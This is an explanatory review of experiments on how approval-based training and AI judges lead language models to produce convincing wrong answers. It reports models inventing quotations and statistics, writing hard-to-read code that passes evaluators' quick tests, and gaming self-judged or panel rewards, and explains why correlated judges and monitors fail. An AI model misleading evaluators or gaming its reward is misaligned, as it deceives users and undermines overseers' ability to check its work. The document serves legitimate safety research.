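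A large lead gave much less protection in conversation. Models with further training adopted the user's wrong answer on 12–52% of questions they could otherwise answer when the user's claim came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came after the model had answered. The OLMo 2 models gave up all the answers they had been surest of. This makes Shapira and colleagues' result about confident models less reassuring. In their formula, p is the share of answers that agree with the user once the user has spoken, and a model can be certain of a fact when asked neutrally but still have a high p after an objection.

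Earlier studies disagree about where sycophancy comes from, partly because they measured different things. Yao and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found that pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions and that RLHF did not change this. They also cite a 2026 study that found that models' tendency to give in to users grew mainly during preference training. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) counted five ways of measuring sycophancy.

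The 12–52% and 61–100% ranges come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so they are weak evidence about large models that reason before answering. As of October 2026, Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

### From stated beliefs to unstated expectations

Shapira and colleagues' theorem applies to any behaviour, whether or not the prompt mentions it, so in theory the same process could make a model's errors match expectations that nobody has stated.

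The experimental evidence on sycophancy applies less well to errors that match evaluators' unstated expectations. A sycophantic model can copy the wrong answer from the prompt, which raw models already tend to do. To match an unstated expectation, a model must learn from past rewards what evaluators accept. Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training generally knows nothing about the paid rater judging its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. It could learn that raters trust a confident tone, for example, but could not tailor an error to one rater's mistaken idea about muscle and fat.

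The crowdworkers' judgments in Sharma and colleagues' study bear more directly on the wider claim, because they were judging answers to someone else's misconception. When they preferred the agreeable answer, they may have shared the false belief or found the answer well argued. Training could reward errors for either reason, even when the prompt states no opinion. But the researchers had told the model to agree, so this comparison shows what people accept and leaves open whether training would teach a model to produce such answers unprompted.

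## The experiment in which trained models misled human evaluators, and its re-examination

Wen and colleagues tested whether approval training teaches a model to write convincing wrong answers. They trained language models on rewards that stood in for human approval, without asking the models to mislead anyone, and then paid people to judge answers from before and after training. People accepted a much larger share of the wrong answers written after training, even on questions the model had got wrong both times.

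In December 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll published a re-examination, which also appeared in ICLR Blogposts. They found that in one of the two tasks, the model usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly, and the reward model lacked the information needed to recognise a correct answer. When they fixed this, accuracy rose sharply, but they did not repeat the human evaluation.

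### Two tasks and three reward signals

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). QuALITY offers four answers to each question, but Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the most popular wrong one. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from a collection called APPS. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

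Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained them to imitate examples (531 for reading and 2,148 for programming), then used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to increase the models' reward.

The experiment used two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study with no time limit. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users give a prompt to two chatbots and choose the better reply. Developers often use such comparisons, so the general model was meant to resemble ordinary RLHF most closely.

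For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked programs mainly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. This is a hand-written rule and not strictly RLHF, but it approximates human approval well. The rule's results correlated with the human evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, slightly below the evaluators' correlation with each other, 0.63. True correctness correlated with the human verdicts at 0.49, so passing the two easy tests predicted human approval better than correctness did.

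### How people judged the answers

Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing website Upwork judged the reading answers. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dropped those who did badly in a training round, for example by agreeing with whatever the model argued. The remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than ordinary raters.

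The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. A 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed, so they could check only parts of it. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on inputs of their own. Everyone rated their confidence that the answer was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. Correct verdicts earned more money. The payment scheme for programming was designed to discourage people from answering "unsure", which may have led them to guess more often, but this applied equally to programs the model wrote before and after training.

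Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each comparison. The model was right both before and after training on about 100 of them, and wrong both times on about 100 others. Each false-positive rate is therefore based on roughly 100 questions and is uncertain by several percentage points, though the rates increased by much more than that.

### Where the extra approval went

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
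|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three experiments. The error rate in the table is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, including rejections of correct answers. With the task-specific reward model, it rose to 58.5%, worse than chance.

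We can use the first two columns to estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers and how much to right ones. Accepting more answers raises approval, but it raises the error rate if those answers are wrong and lowers it if they are right. If accuracy did not change, the number of additional wrong answers accepted per 100 answers is half the sum of the two increases, and the number of additional right answers accepted is half the difference.

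In programming, this means people accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and no more right ones. With the general reward model, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one, and with the task-specific reward model, about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones. Nearly all the extra approval was therefore for errors, although small changes in accuracy would alter these estimates slightly.

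Filtering cannot explain the rise in the false-positive rate, because that rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both times. The comparison is even closer in the reading task, where each question had only one wrong answer. When the model got one of those questions wrong both times, it gave the same wrong answer but argued for it differently.

The evaluators were no less careful with outputs from after training. Readers used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, while programmers spent slightly longer on programs from after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones: 71% of the readers with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one, and 90% of the programmers. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten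 evaluators. An average increase as large as theirs would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

### How the wrong answers changed

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but what it invented before training was often irrelevant or made no sense. One question was what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The model wrongly answered that publishers would have more funds. Before training, it supported this with general remarks about lower costs and more submissions. After training, it produced what looked like a long quotation, with named researchers and precise figures for the benefits to the British, American and Australian economies. The figures had nothing to do with publishers' income, but the evaluator accepted the answer and cited the "statistics in the article" as a reason.

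The arguments also became more consistent. In one case, the starting model explained in detail why answer A was right and then chose B, and the evaluator complained that it had argued for both. After training, the model argued for a single wrong answer throughout. Its reasoning could still be faulty, but the faults were harder to see. A typical argument had several plausible steps, one of which did not follow from the step before.

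The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, although the model had never seen those tests. In one problem, the program had to decide whether a row of numbers, each either 1 or −1, could be rearranged so that a given stretch added up to zero. The starting model put its reasoning into a short, separate function, where the evaluator easily found the mistake. The trained model's program had no such function and used complicated nested loops, so the evaluator relied on tests and accepted the program when it passed them all. It passed only 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

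Wrong programs written after training generally had fewer separate functions and more complex structures. The reward required programs to pass simple tests, which explains why these did. But a test checks only a program's output, so the reward doesn't explain why they were harder to read.

Zhang also trained small coding models against weak tests, but the share of wrong programs that passed those tests did not rise. Wen and colleagues used larger models and only two tests, chosen for being easy, and had people make the final judgments. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results, so Wen and colleagues' programming result may not hold for weak tests in general.

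Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its output is bad. Their probe did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model, although a similar probe was almost perfect at recognising flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. The approval-trained model may have had no internal sign of deceit, since approval training can produce misleading answers without any intention to deceive.

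### Training the same models on correctness

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness. The reading model received a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for a program that passed every test. People then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Accuracy improved in both tasks. Human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the approval rewards. This broadly agrees with the reweighting formula, which predicts no rise. A later experiment with AI judges produced a similar contrast. Further training alone therefore does not explain why the errors became more convincing.

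The programming control is fairly easy to interpret. Evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether a program was correct. The reading control is harder to interpret because its reward ignored the argument. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators answered "unsure", which counted as rejection. Some of the difference in the reading task may therefore come from not rewarding the argument, rather than from rewarding correctness. A reward for correct answers with clear arguments would have made a better comparison, but Wen and colleagues did not test one.

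### What the model and the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the experiment to AI feedback, and began by running the original code for the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. Then they noticed that their trained models each favoured one letter, A or B, and gave it in about 98% of answers. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases. This habit was visible only to someone who compared many outputs.

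A possible reason is that the code, to save memory, cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions. It judged that they did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o is not a perfect judge, but it could answer more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so its estimates are probably close.

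Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 could handle at most 4,096 tokens. But that maximum is about 8.5 times the limit in the code, and Llama 3.1, which could handle far longer texts, had come out a couple of months before the paper.

The reward models had even less information. They were given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage, so they could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one and could score an argument only by how it sounded. A model trained this way can hardly earn more reward by being right, but it can earn more by arguing better for whichever answer it gives. The invented statistics about open-access journals are what one would expect from such training.

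The 2024 paper does not mention that the code shortened the passages. An appendix lists the inputs to each stage of training, but it omits the passage from the entries for both the reward model and the model in training. The model in training did receive part of the passage, so readers could not have worked out that the two models' inputs differed.

The control's accuracy improved, which Wen and colleagues took as evidence that their training method worked. If the control used the same shortened passages, a reward that tracked correctness could still help the reading model learn a little about correctness, perhaps from the minority of passages that were sufficient to answer the question or from patterns in the wording of the answers. Chandna and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the model could not learn to be right and so could raise its reward only by exploiting the reward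 model.

The programming task had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs that were harder for people to read, which would account for the change that the two easy tests do not explain. But they would be somewhat surprised if these problems caused most of the effect in programming. Nothing prevented the two tests from running properly.

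### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model after making three changes. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and rewrote the instructions so that the model gave its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

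Besides changing the order of the answer, the new instructions told the model that a checker would mark each quotation as verified or unverified, depending on whether it appeared word for word in the passage. They also told the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. Human judges had similar help in the earlier study that supplied the verdicts for the task-specific reward model. This safeguard is sensible, but it directly counters the invented quotations that had fooled people in the original experiment, so the rise in accuracy came from a training set-up that was better protected against fabrication as well as better informed.

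To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers reran the experiment with the new model and instructions, but again shortened the passages for the model and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, the same as guessing. Learning to answer correctly required access to the full passage.

But this run did not reproduce the original pattern either. Chandna and colleagues counted a model as exploiting its reward model if the reward rose while accuracy fell, and here accuracy did not fall. They conclude that the original result is fragile, since it disappeared with a change of model or a modest change of instructions. They did not test those two changes separately, so it is unclear which one made the result disappear.

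The result also contradicts the claim in their summary that the exploitation was due entirely to the shortened passages and the reward model's lack of access to the text. If that were true, restoring both faults should have brought the exploitation back, but it did not. The run supports the weaker conclusion that these faults prevented the model from learning the task and may have contributed to the exploitation together with something else in the original set-up.

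Chandna and colleagues call their evidence partial. They had no new human verdicts, did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, and did not repeat the programming training. Cost was one reason, since a single run with full passages occupied eight expensive processors for about three days. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem because it also lacked the passage. For programming, they only checked that the published starting model was about as accurate as the original paper reported and measured how much text the code cut off.

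### The reply on limited supervision

The two teams discussed the problems but did not reach agreement. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team said the reward models' flaws were an intentional part of the design. The original team wrote in reply that it had withheld the passage to imitate realistic supervision, in which people with little time cannot check every answer against a long article. Earlier research on supervising AI systems had also given judges less information than the models they judged. The team added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts even if the largest laboratories can.

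In its reply, the team also defends the word "unintended". It had not told the models to deceive, given them deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. Its reward models were flawed, but their flaws differ from a person's, so a model that learned to exploit a reward model would not necessarily have fooled people. The team describes the experiment as a model organism, a system that researchers build to have a problem so that they can study it, and argues that intention is a matter of degree.

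The reward models were poor stand-ins for the human evaluators, although limited supervision is a realistic concern. People in the final study had three minutes with the full passage, while the reward models were given none of it. The judges whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit and could see which quotations were genuine. Developers might well have evaluators who can check only part of an article, but they would have little reason to train a model to answer questions about articles that neither it nor its evaluator had access to.

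Describing the experiment as a model organism also fits badly with the original paper. Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with studies that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked", and said their own results came from "standard, innocuous practices". Readers would have assumed that the reward model could read the passage. The criticism is right on this point, whether the passage was left out by mistake or on purpose.

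### Which findings survive

Chandna and colleagues did not dispute the human evaluations. People judged answers to the same questions without knowing which came from the trained model, and they accepted many more of the wrong answers after the model was trained. Faults in the training do not invalidate that measurement, but they affect how widely the result applies. The reading experiments show that approval training can make errors more convincing when the model usually cannot find the right answer and the evaluator cannot check it.

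The results also show that the effect can carry over to a better-informed evaluator. The reading model learned to get high scores from reward models that had no access to the passage, and its arguments then persuaded people who could read it. A developer therefore cannot assume that a quick human check will catch the errors that training with a weaker automatic evaluator encouraged.

The reading results are poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues expect that the faults inflated it. This is plausible because both faults made arguing well more rewarding than finding the right answer. They still accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they think the risk is real for future models.

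The criticism affects the programming result less. The reward there depended on running the program, and passing two tests is some evidence that a program is correct. The evaluators also had more time and could run the program themselves. But the experiment had only ten evaluators, nobody has tested how much the cut-off descriptions mattered, and the reward came from a rule the researchers wrote. The result shows what can happen when a developer rewards work for passing the kind of quick check that people use, which is a narrower finding than one about RLHF in general.

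### Whether the repaired model's errors were convincing

The repaired model still answered 28% of questions incorrectly. Nobody showed these answers to people, so it is unknown whether they were more or less convincing than the starting model's errors.

Chandna and colleagues argue that a model must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, and that after the repairs it no longer exploited its reward model. But their measure of exploitation depends on accuracy, which can rise while the remaining errors become more convincing, as in the worked example of the reweighting formula. The repaired model's errors could therefore be more convincing even though it is more accurate. They could also be less convincing, since training with a reward model that can check quotations might lead the model to make errors that people can check more easily too.

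The same gap affects the run with shortened passages. The important change in the original study was that people accepted more wrong answers while accuracy stayed about the same. If reward rose in the later run while accuracy remained near 50%, Chandna and colleagues would not have counted this as exploitation, even if the arguments for wrong answers had become more persuasive.

Higher accuracy would still help users. Suppose people accepted 47% of the wrong answers from the repaired experiment's starting model, the rate that Wen and colleagues measured before training with the general reward model. Out of 1,000 answers, 510 would be wrong and people would accept about 240 of those. After training, only 280 would be wrong, so people would have to accept more than 85% of them for the number of accepted errors to rise. The repairs therefore probably reduced the number of errors that people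 would accept, whatever they did to the false-positive rate.

Researchers could settle the matter by taking the repaired model and its starting model, selecting the questions that both get wrong, and having people judge the models' arguments under the original three-minute limit. Longer limits would show whether people still miss the errors when they have time to read the passage properly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study evaluators of differing ability, or feedback more detailed than right or wrong.

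A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. This supports the idea that approval and misleading language can increase together. But the study measured how often the model used such language, which can increase without people accepting a larger share of the model's wrong answers.

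## Training against an AI judge: wrong answers that other judges accept too

An AI judge can reward convincing errors even when it has all the information it needs. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading task could not see the passage, but the judge in Zhou's 2026 experiment saw every problem in full and could solve 93% of them when it answered them itself. Training a model on this judge's verdicts still raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%.

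### How the model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it exactly. In each of two rounds, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters generated four answers to each of 128 problems. The same model then judged each answer using the problem, the working and the final answer, but no answer key. It scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones.

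Zhou measured the results with an answer key that neither the model nor the judge ever saw, on 1,319 GSM8K problems that were not used in training. The model therefore could not have raised its pass rate by memorising wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and making it reply in a fixed format with a final answer and brief working. The model then got most problems wrong, which left many errors for training to act on.

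### Evidence that the errors themselves changed

If 94% of answers passed and only about 20% were right, at least 74% were wrong but accepted by the judge. About 80% were wrong, so the false-positive rate after training was at least 92%. On a slightly easier sample of 128 test problems, Zhou measured a rise in this rate from 65% to 89%. Filtering cannot explain a rise this large, because it would have raised accuracy.

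Because the model was judging itself, training could also have made it a more lenient judge. Zhou checked this with a judge that stayed fixed throughout training. It also accepted more of the wrong answers from later in training, so the answers themselves must have changed. They had become shorter and had no added decoration, so the model had not simply learned the wordiness and formatting that reward models tend to overvalue.

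As a control, Zhou trained the same model on exact correctness. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, but the judge's pass rate showed no comparable rise. The inflation therefore came from the reward for approval, not from further training alone.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, the effect appeared in only three of five runs. In those three, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no real change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two runs, neither rate rose. The answers in the three affected runs became longer, whereas Qwen3's became shorter, so length does not indicate whether a model has learned to make convincing errors.

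Selection alone can produce the same inflation, because a judge can pick out convincing errors that the model already makes. Zhou had an untrained Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one that the judge rated highest. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 points with one program per problem and by 59 points with 16, although the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

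All of Zhou's trained models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most were versions of Qwen3. *Checking the Checkers* reviewed 46 training studies, and 44 of them used a Qwen model.

### Judges from other families

An error might fool one judge because of a quirk in that model, so Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to judges not used in its training. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers produced before training and 57% of those produced after. A Gemma judge accepted 76% and 92%, respectively. A Qwen3 judge 3.5 times the size of the trained model accepted 77% of the wrong answers produced after training.

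Zhou also combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three did. After training, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. In the 55% run, the strictest judge accepted 57% on its own, so the other two blocked almost nothing that it accepted. On 255 problems, at least one judge had rejected the model's earlier answer, but all three accepted its wrong answer after training. On 117 of these, all three had rejected the earlier answer.

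Using the unanimous panel as the reward did not solve the problem. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. A larger Qwen3 judge outside the panel accepted 56% of wrong answers before this training and 85% after it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, that a model trained against one AI judge can learn to produce outputs that stronger judges not used in training also approve. When the judge did not reason before scoring, using a larger one only delayed the problem.

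Zhou did not show the answers to people. Wen and colleagues' human study suggests that errors a model learns by training against an automatic evaluator can fool people too, but it used different tasks, and a person who redoes the arithmetic would catch most of the errors in Zhou's study.

### Why judges that respond to plausibility fail together

Zhou's explanation is that judges mostly score how plausible an answer seems. Some judges are stricter than others, but if each is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, training that makes errors more plausible will make every judge more likely to accept them.

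Suppose three judges each accept 90% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of implausible ones, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. If half of the wrong answers are plausible, each judge accepts 50% of wrong answers. Three fully independent judges with that rate would all accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. These three do so 36.5% of the time, because they all tend to accept the plausible ones. If training makes 90% of the wrong answers plausible, the three judges will unanimously accept 66% of wrong answers.

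Zhou proves a general version of this result. As plausibility rises and each judge's acceptance rate approaches 100%, the panel's rate does too, whether the panel decides by average, majority or unanimous vote.

Disagreement among the judges is not a reliable warning of a shared error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect such an error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 4 with every judge overrating it by 4 points, and distinguishing these cases requires an outside check.

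Judges are also less likely to reject a stronger model's errors, even when the model wasn't trained against a judge. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests this is because a strong model that makes an early mistake tends to carry it consistently through the rest of the solution, while a weak model is more likely to contradict itself. Greater ability probably doesn't explain Zhou's result, because the model's accuracy barely changed.

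### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Researchers summarise how much judges' errors overlap as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. As n grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ r, so extra judges soon add very little.

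Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as a panel of judges on questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people chose. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the majority verdict would have been right about 94% of the time if judges of the same individual ability had made independent errors. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

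Judges can be more accurate without their mistakes being more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

A panel of judges can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judge configurations and found that the panel outperformed each of its members. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family helped more than giving an existing model a new prompt.

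| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading and open models mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A panel with more effective votes can still be less accurate. The mixed panel in the table had more than twice as many effective votes as the three leading models, but its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for theirs.

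These figures come from fixed sets of answers, so they probably understate the problem in training, where the reward favours errors the judges share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that training against a majority vote of five judges did the same damage as training against one, because all five had the same uncertainty.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses systems that release an answer only if several verifiers in a row accept it. The errors that every verifier almost always accepts limit how well such a system can work. If the verifiers always accept one wrong answer in ten, and each independently catches 80% of the others, a single verifier lets through 28% of wrong answers. Five verifiers let through about 10%, and adding more will not bring that below 10%. Developers must test verifiers on the model's own errors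 to find this limit, because a verifier that catches artificial mistakes well may still miss the ones the model tends to make.

### The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers

The gap between a judge's pass rate and the model's accuracy has a simple upper limit. Let a be the accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the false-positive rate. Subtracting a from Zhou's formula for total approval, which here is the pass rate, gives:

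gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

The gap therefore equals the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are right but rejected. It is largest when the judge accepts every answer (t = f = 1), and it then equals 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. In Zhou's main experiment, this maximum was about 80 points and the gap reached about 74.

The next table shows the results for four sizes of Qwen3 model on the sample of 128 problems, rounded to whole numbers.

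| Parameters | Pass rate after training | Accuracy after training | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 79% | 16% | 64 points | 84 points |
| 4 billion | 91% | 30% | 61 points | 70 points |
| 8 billion | 95% | 33% | 62 points | 67 points |
| 14 billion | 92% | 39% | 53 points | 61 points |

The bound follows from arithmetic, so no experiment could break it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. In practice, it shows that a judge's approval could be badly misleading on tasks the model mostly gets wrong. It does not limit the false-positive rate. If a model is right 95% of the time, the gap is only 5 points even if the judge accepts every wrong answer.

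The bound helps explain why Zhou found little or no inflation when the model could reason step by step. If a model solves 93% of the problems, the gap can be at most 7 points. The effect was also small or absent on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, and weaker when Zhou trained a Llama model. The main result therefore describes models working on problems too hard for them under the test conditions, and may not hold for every subject or model.

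High accuracy early in training doesn't guarantee high accuracy later. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K using its own verdicts as the reward, but let it write out full solutions. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the answer key. When they continued training well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The gap between reward and accuracy could be no more than 10 points at 90% accuracy, but that limit grew as accuracy fell.

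The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or declaring it the only logical conclusion. This was a cruder way of winning approval than in Zhou's experiment, where the errors came without such additions. Averaging the scores of four different judges did not prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the true answer for 1% of the training problems largely prevented it.

### Making the judge answer first

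Careful instructions can reduce a judge's false positives. In *RLSR* (2025), an earlier experiment with self-judging, training worked only after the researchers redesigned the judge's prompt to reduce false positives. Zhou told the judge to redo the calculation and reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers.

Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and counted the model's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the model's answer while writing its own. In the problem about the three children's pictures, if the judge writes down 41, 31 is rejected however sensible the working looks.

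With this rule, a wrong answer can pass only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the answer being judged does not influence the judge, the false-positive rate cannot exceed the judge's own error rate, which was about 7%. In practice it was lower because the judge's mistakes rarely coincided with the model's. The rate of 71.9% is about ten times this limit, so the judge that Zhou had told to recalculate must still have been relying on the answer it was given. Lin, Wei and colleagues had already found in *Do Before You Judge*, across 11 models and 21 tasks, that a model's skill at a task only weakly predicts its skill at judging that task, mainly because the response being judged sways the judge. They also proposed giving the judge its own answer as a reference.

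Hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and still accepted 97% of right ones. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The new reward prevented the inflation but hardly changed the model's accuracy at arithmetic.

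Extra tokens for reasoning may explain part of the improvement. When Zhou tested the remedy on the Gemma model's answers, the judge that solved the problems first could reason and write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256.

The remedy fails if the judge cannot do the task. On the coding problems, having the judge solve each problem first reduced the gap between pass rate and true success rate from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it widened the gap from 59 to 64 points.

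It can also fail if the judge and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli cites research on more than 350 language models which found that, on some benchmarks, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. The risk is greatest when the comparison answer comes from the model in training. Some developers, for example, reward a model for matching the most common of its own answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps while the reward kept rising.

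Finally, the judge needs something definite to compare, and two good essays or research plans may not match. Zhou leaves such tasks to future work. One alternative is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of the judge so that one can point out the other's errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, reports that training with debate made models less likely to win reward by persuading the judge instead of doing the task correctly.

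## Which of a judge's mistakes carry over to new questions

If an AI judge accepts Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model may learn to give that answer without changing how it answers other questions. Approval training shapes a model's errors in general only if the model learns something it can apply to new questions. In Zhou's arithmetic experiment, judges also accepted more of the wrong answers to new problems, so the model had learned something that carried over, but the experiment does not identify what it was.

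Yue and Vance studied how a judge's mistakes carry over, using short factual questions. Their models memorised individual wrong answers that a judge had rewarded, with little effect on other questions. But when the judge's mistakes followed a pattern that the model could recognise, a handful of mistakes changed the model's behaviour on a whole category of new questions.

### Answering or saying "I don't know"

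Yue and Vance trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, in 814 separate runs. Each run trained a model on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. The model earned 1 point if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

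Some runs used an answer key. Others used one of five AI judges about the same size as the models. These judges saw the question and the model's answer but not the correct answer. Still other runs used a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, or graders with errors the researchers had planted. No people graded answers during training.

Each of the five judges gave a probability that the answer was correct, and the researchers set the threshold for accepting it. At the usual 50% threshold, a judge based on Qwen3.5 accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers on one set of questions, and Llama learned to answer almost everything. To teach a model to abstain, the researchers had to make the judges stricter. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers. Since 83% of Llama's answers to those questions were right, a judge that strict had to reject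 more than half of the right ones.

### Rewarded wrong answers stayed with their own questions

On training questions, judges were 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept wrong answers from the model they had trained. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

The result was even clearer with a grader built to accept a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a scrambled code that no model could predict. After the models were trained, the grader accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

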